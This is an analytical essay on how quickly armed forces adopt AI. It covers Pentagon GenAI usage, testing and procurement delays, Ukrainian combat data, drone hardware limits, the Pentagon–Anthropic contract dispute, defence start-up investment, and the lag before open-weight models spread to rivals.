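Many analysts expect the delay to be short because AI is a dual-use technology. Similar image-recognition software can tag holiday photographs or pick out vehicles in drone video. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) explains that such technology spreads because companies sell their products abroad, competitors copy whatever makes money, and researchers publish much of their code. Railways spread this way in the 19th century. Companies built them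 to carry goods, so they soon covered many countries and no army could gain a lasting advantage from them.

But Horowitz also argues that access to a technology is not enough. In the mid-19th century every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first used its aircraft mainly to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned carriers into mobile airfields.

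In Horowitz's theory, how quickly an armed force adopts a new technology depends on what it costs and how much the organisation has to change. This implies that armed forces will be quick to adopt AI that helps people do their existing jobs, and slow to adopt AI that threatens high-status jobs or favourite weapons. He gives Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video automatically, as an example of easy adoption. His example of resistance is the X-47B, an experimental drone that could land on an aircraft carrier by itself. The US Navy paid for a drone that refuels crewed fighters instead of developing the X-47B into an armed aircraft.

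The most important military uses may also have no civilian equivalent. No company needs software to coordinate a battle, for example. Rivals would find such software hard to copy, so the first country to develop it could stay ahead for longer.

Horowitz expected that an algorithm would need far less computing power once it was trained. That assumption now looks wrong, because the need for hardware grows as soldiers use AI more. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the Pentagon did not have enough compute and had to match the size of its models to their tasks to reduce the cost of inference.

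### How far adoption has gone

American adoption has followed the pattern that Horowitz predicted. About 80,000 people in the defence department used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in early 2025. Harper reports that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial models that opened in December 2025. About 500,000 used generative AI almost every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher official figure from the same week. The two officials must have used counts from different dates or defined a user differently.

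Much of this is office work. More than 100,000 people also use the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and helps them sort and analyse intelligence. The armed forces can use both systems without giving up a weapon or closing a career path.

The Pentagon took years to adopt ChatGPT, even though adoption was easy. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. The Pentagon opened its own version on its GenAI platform 45 months later, on 31 August 2026, for work with sensitive but unclassified information, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*. Google's Gemini had already been on the platform since December 2025. New models should arrive faster now that the platform exists.

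Armed forces have also used AI in combat, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela. In its 2026 war on Iran, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan groups of strikes, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). The number of targets does not show how many strikes depended on AI or whether AI improved the choice of targets.

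Weapons budgets have changed less. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill worth nearly $1.1 trillion, of which $6.2 billion, or about 0.6%, is for drones and defences against them. The F-35, a crewed fighter, gets $14 billion for purchases, upkeep and development. This comparison understates spending on AI, which is spread across many other programmes, and some of the money for drones was to come from a separate $350 billion package. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone spending if Congress rejected that package. Such cuts would test Horowitz's theory, because they would take money from the weapons that established parts of the armed forces value most.

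China's armed forces publish no comparable user figures. Horowitz cited 2017 research showing that they were funding a wide range of AI projects, some with private companies. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a study for the British think tank Chatham House, says Beijing sees effective military use as part of winning the AI race. She thinks China is better placed in two parts of that race, spreading AI through the economy and finding uses for it, than in the third, developing the best models.

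China's armed forces face organisational obstacles too. In 2018, after two decades of work on carrier operations, the Chinese navy was only beginning to become competent at them. Progress with software is harder to see than a new aircraft carrier, so Horowitz expects governments to assume the worst about their rivals.

### Buying and testing

Armed forces buy most weapons through long programmes with fixed requirements, while AI developers replace their models every few months. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticised "the lagging pace of acquisitions and procurement of innovative technologies" and the slow use of battlefield lessons in training and doctrine. A drone maker has little reason to build a factory for an order that may not be repeated, and the committee argued that progress on drones, munitions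 and its other priorities depends on steady yearly funding rather than one-off payments alone.

Testing takes time as well. Suppose an army wants to be 95% confident that a drone's software misidentifies fewer than one target in 100. If the tests are independent and the software makes no mistakes, the number of tests n must satisfy

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 299. To show an error rate below one in 1,000, the army would need 2,995 tests without a mistake. An update can change how the software behaves, so the testers may have to start again each time. An army that skips the updates avoids this work but falls further behind commercial AI.

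The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble combat. An enemy will change its camouflage and jamming once it learns what the software can recognise. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026), a report for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, therefore recommends testing AI against battlefield conditions that were missing from its training data.

### Combat data

Commercial developers can collect text and pictures from the web, but they usually can't get pictures of camouflaged vehicles taken through smoke by a jammed drone. Armed forces hold much of this material on secret networks, and a country that has not fought recently may have very little of it.

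Ukraine has far more. Oleksandr Dmitriev, the founder of the non-profit system OCHI, told Reuters in December 2024 that the system had collected 2 million hours of drone video since 2022 from more than 15,000 crews. Most of this video is useful for training only after someone labels what it shows. If analysts took one picture from each minute of video and spent ten seconds labelling it, they would need about 330,000 hours to label 120 million pictures. That is a year's work for 170 people, which a country at war can afford.

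Ukraine also uses the data as a bargaining asset. In January 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a system that would let allies train their own AI models on Ukrainian combat data. The data will lose value as Russian tactics and equipment change.

Bego cites reports that Ukrainian drones and AI systems routinely outperform those of Western companies. Data explain only part of this advantage. Ukrainian engineers can also test a change at the front and correct it quickly, and that ability is harder to share than a collection of video.

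### Weapons without a connection

Frontier models run in data centres, so a soldier or drone needs a connection to use them. Daniels advises American forces to assume that they will have poor communications or none in most future operations, because enemies will jam signals and attack networks and satellites. The most capable models may therefore be available at headquarters but not at the front.

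A small drone can't carry the hardware these models need. An H100 draws 700 watts, enough to drain a 100-watt-hour battery in under nine minutes. A more realistic chip might have 8 gigabytes of memory and read 100 gigabytes per second. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 16 billion weights would fill that memory, while Llama 3.1 405B would need about 200 gigabytes. The chip would have to read all 8 gigabytes of the smaller model for each token, so it could produce at most about 12 tokens a second.

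Software that recognises vehicles can be much smaller. A network with 10 million weights takes up 10 megabytes at 8 bits per weight, so the same chip can check many pictures a second. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) separates military AI into generative AI, classification, prediction and autonomy. The table compares language models, the main kind of generative AI, with the software that guides drones.

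| | Language models | Software that guides drones |
|---|---|---|
| Typical military use | Summarising reports, planning, writing code | Recognising and following targets |
| Where it runs | Mostly in data centres | On the drone |
| Main training data | Text, code and problems with checkable answers | Video and other sensor recordings |
| Effect of jamming | Can cut users off | Can leave it working |

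A record score for a language model is weak evidence that drones are about to improve, because the link between the two is indirect. Engineers can use a large model to write a drone's software or label its training pictures.

Drones in Ukraine also have less autonomy than descriptions of the war often suggest. According to Bego, AI mainly helps pilots lock on to targets and get round Russian jamming. In the last part of a flight, for example, a drone can keep following a target after losing contact with its pilot. The pilot still chooses the target, and the software needs to work for only a few seconds. Coordinating hundreds of drones that lose contact with each other is much harder.

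### Soldiers' trust

An army can buy a system that works well and still gain little from it. Suppose software identifies vehicles correctly 95% of the time and a tired soldier 85% of the time. If the soldier ignores the software in half of all cases, regardless of whether it is right, overall accuracy is 90%, and the army gets only half of the improvement the software could have provided.

Trusting the software completely is dangerous too. Kunertova considers people more vulnerable than the data, algorithms or computers in a military AI system. People fall for deception and can lose skills as they hand over more of their work. Complex systems also fail by accident in ways that are hard to distinguish from enemy interference, so a soldier may not know whether to restart a system or stop using it.

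Daniels treats trust as a separate problem from buying the technology. He recommends more training, clearer rules on who is responsible for a system, and faster feedback from soldiers to manufacturers. He also draws on the experience of Tesla and John Deere, which makes self-driving tractors. Both companies could learn from customers' daily use and send out improvements. An army at peace has fewer chances to learn this way. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, recommends simulations and exercises to build personnel's trust in the drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters.

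### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Because the best general models come from private companies, armed forces also depend on those companies' terms. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still forbade using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared its products a risk to the department's supply chain. On 6 March the department ordered their removal within 180 days. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the court opinion that gives these dates.

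Anthropic considered AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons, while Hegseth argued that a model with too many restrictions would also be unreliable, because it could stop working during an operation.

Courts have so far ruled partly for each side. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down one of two designations and blocked an order barring military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Together, the rulings let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems but not bar every defence contractor from doing business with Anthropic.

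In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that seventeen former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". In November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

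The Pentagon needed about seven months to stop using Claude. According to the Korean news site iNews24, which cites the BBC, the 180-day period ended on 2 September, but the Pentagon finished only around the start of October because Claude was built into several systems, including Maven. OpenAI, Google and xAI replaced Anthropic. The Pentagon could do without one leading developer only because others were willing to accept its terms. If they had all imposed the same limits as Anthropic, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or rely on weaker models.

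The dispute also shows that privately owned compute adds to a country's military power only if its owners cooperate. A government could force them to, but the former officials' warning suggests that companies may avoid defence work if a contract disagreement can get them blacklisted.

### Defence start-ups and their investors

Companies founded to sell to armed forces are less likely to object to military uses. According to Bego, venture-backed defence companies in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion from January to October 2025, more than twice as much as in all of 2024. She puts total private investment in defence in 2025 at over $48 billion, but the report she cites dates from August, so it can't cover the whole year.

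The venture total is only about 4% of the roughly $200 billion that investors put into private AI companies in 2025. Defence start-ups therefore have little chance of training their own frontier models. They can instead adapt existing models, build narrower software, or combine software with aircraft and sensors, as Germany's Helsing and America's Anduril do.

European investment is growing quickly from a low base. Bego cites an estimate that venture investment in dual-use AI in the European Union rose about 80% between 2024 and 2025. But American investment in defence technology is still about three times that of NATO's European members combined.

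Investment is an early sign of adoption because it shows what investors expect governments to buy, but governments may not place the orders. Start-ups face the same slow purchasing as older arms makers and have less money to survive the wait. Defence revenue and repeat orders would be better evidence that their products are reaching soldiers.

### How abilities reach rivals and weaker groups

A developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber ability. A group that could never train a frontier model can therefore expect to get similar hacking ability about half a year after the leading companies release a model that has it. Export controls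 can limit how many copies of a model a country runs, but they cannot stop the country from downloading it.

If a rival has to wait for the open-weight version, the leading country's head start is

head start = open-weight lag + rival's adoption time − own adoption time

If the open-weight lag is 6.5 months and both sides take two years to adopt a new model, the leading country has it in service 6.5 months before its rival. If the rival takes only one year, it is ready 5.5 months before the leader, despite starting with an older model. The Pentagon spent seven months removing Claude, about as long as the open-weight lag.

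How much the head start matters depends on how much better the leader's model is than the one its rival uses. METR's time horizon for software tasks has recently doubled about every 131 days, so a model 6.5 months ahead could handle tasks nearly three times as long. But hackers can avoid the lag by using stolen or resold access to closed models.

Cyber ability spreads especially easily because an attacker needs only software, rented computers and a way into the target. Horowitz expected military abilities based on software to spread faster than those based on hardware. A group that downloads a model for planning air attacks, for example, still needs aircraft.

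Abilities also spread through trade and through people who change jobs. Ukraine is making deals to share its drone expertise with European, American and Middle Eastern partners, and Israel's technology companies employ many veterans of its armed forces. Bego argues that smaller countries could gain further if investors lost interest in expensive frontier models and developers turned to cheaper open ones. A fall in AI investment could therefore slow progress in the best models while helping weaker countries catch up.

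### Figures that would show the lag shrinking

| Figure | Latest value | Sign of faster adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before a new commercial model reaches secret networks | No regular public figure | Weeks instead of many months |
| American defence personnel who use generative AI almost daily | About 500,000 of 3 million | A rising share, including in combat units |
| Time to remove one developer's models | About 7 months for Claude | Less than the 180 days allowed |
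| Drones and counter-drone systems in the Senate's 2027 bill | $6.2 billion, about 0.6% of the total | A rising share that continues for several years |
| Open-weight lag in cyber ability | 6 to 7 months | A shorter lag, which would help rivals and weaker groups |

The first figure would be the most useful because it measures the delay directly. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that frontier models would also go onto the networks for secret and top-secret work, Harper reports. If the Pentagon published each model's release date and the date staff could first use it on those networks, outsiders could see whether the delay was shrinking.

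An armed force can raise its number of AI users by giving everyone a chatbot, without changing how it fights. Exercises in which units with and without AI faced the same opponent under jamming would give better evidence. Comparing how long each unit took to find a target, and how often it chose the wrong one, would show whether the advances had reached the people who need them.
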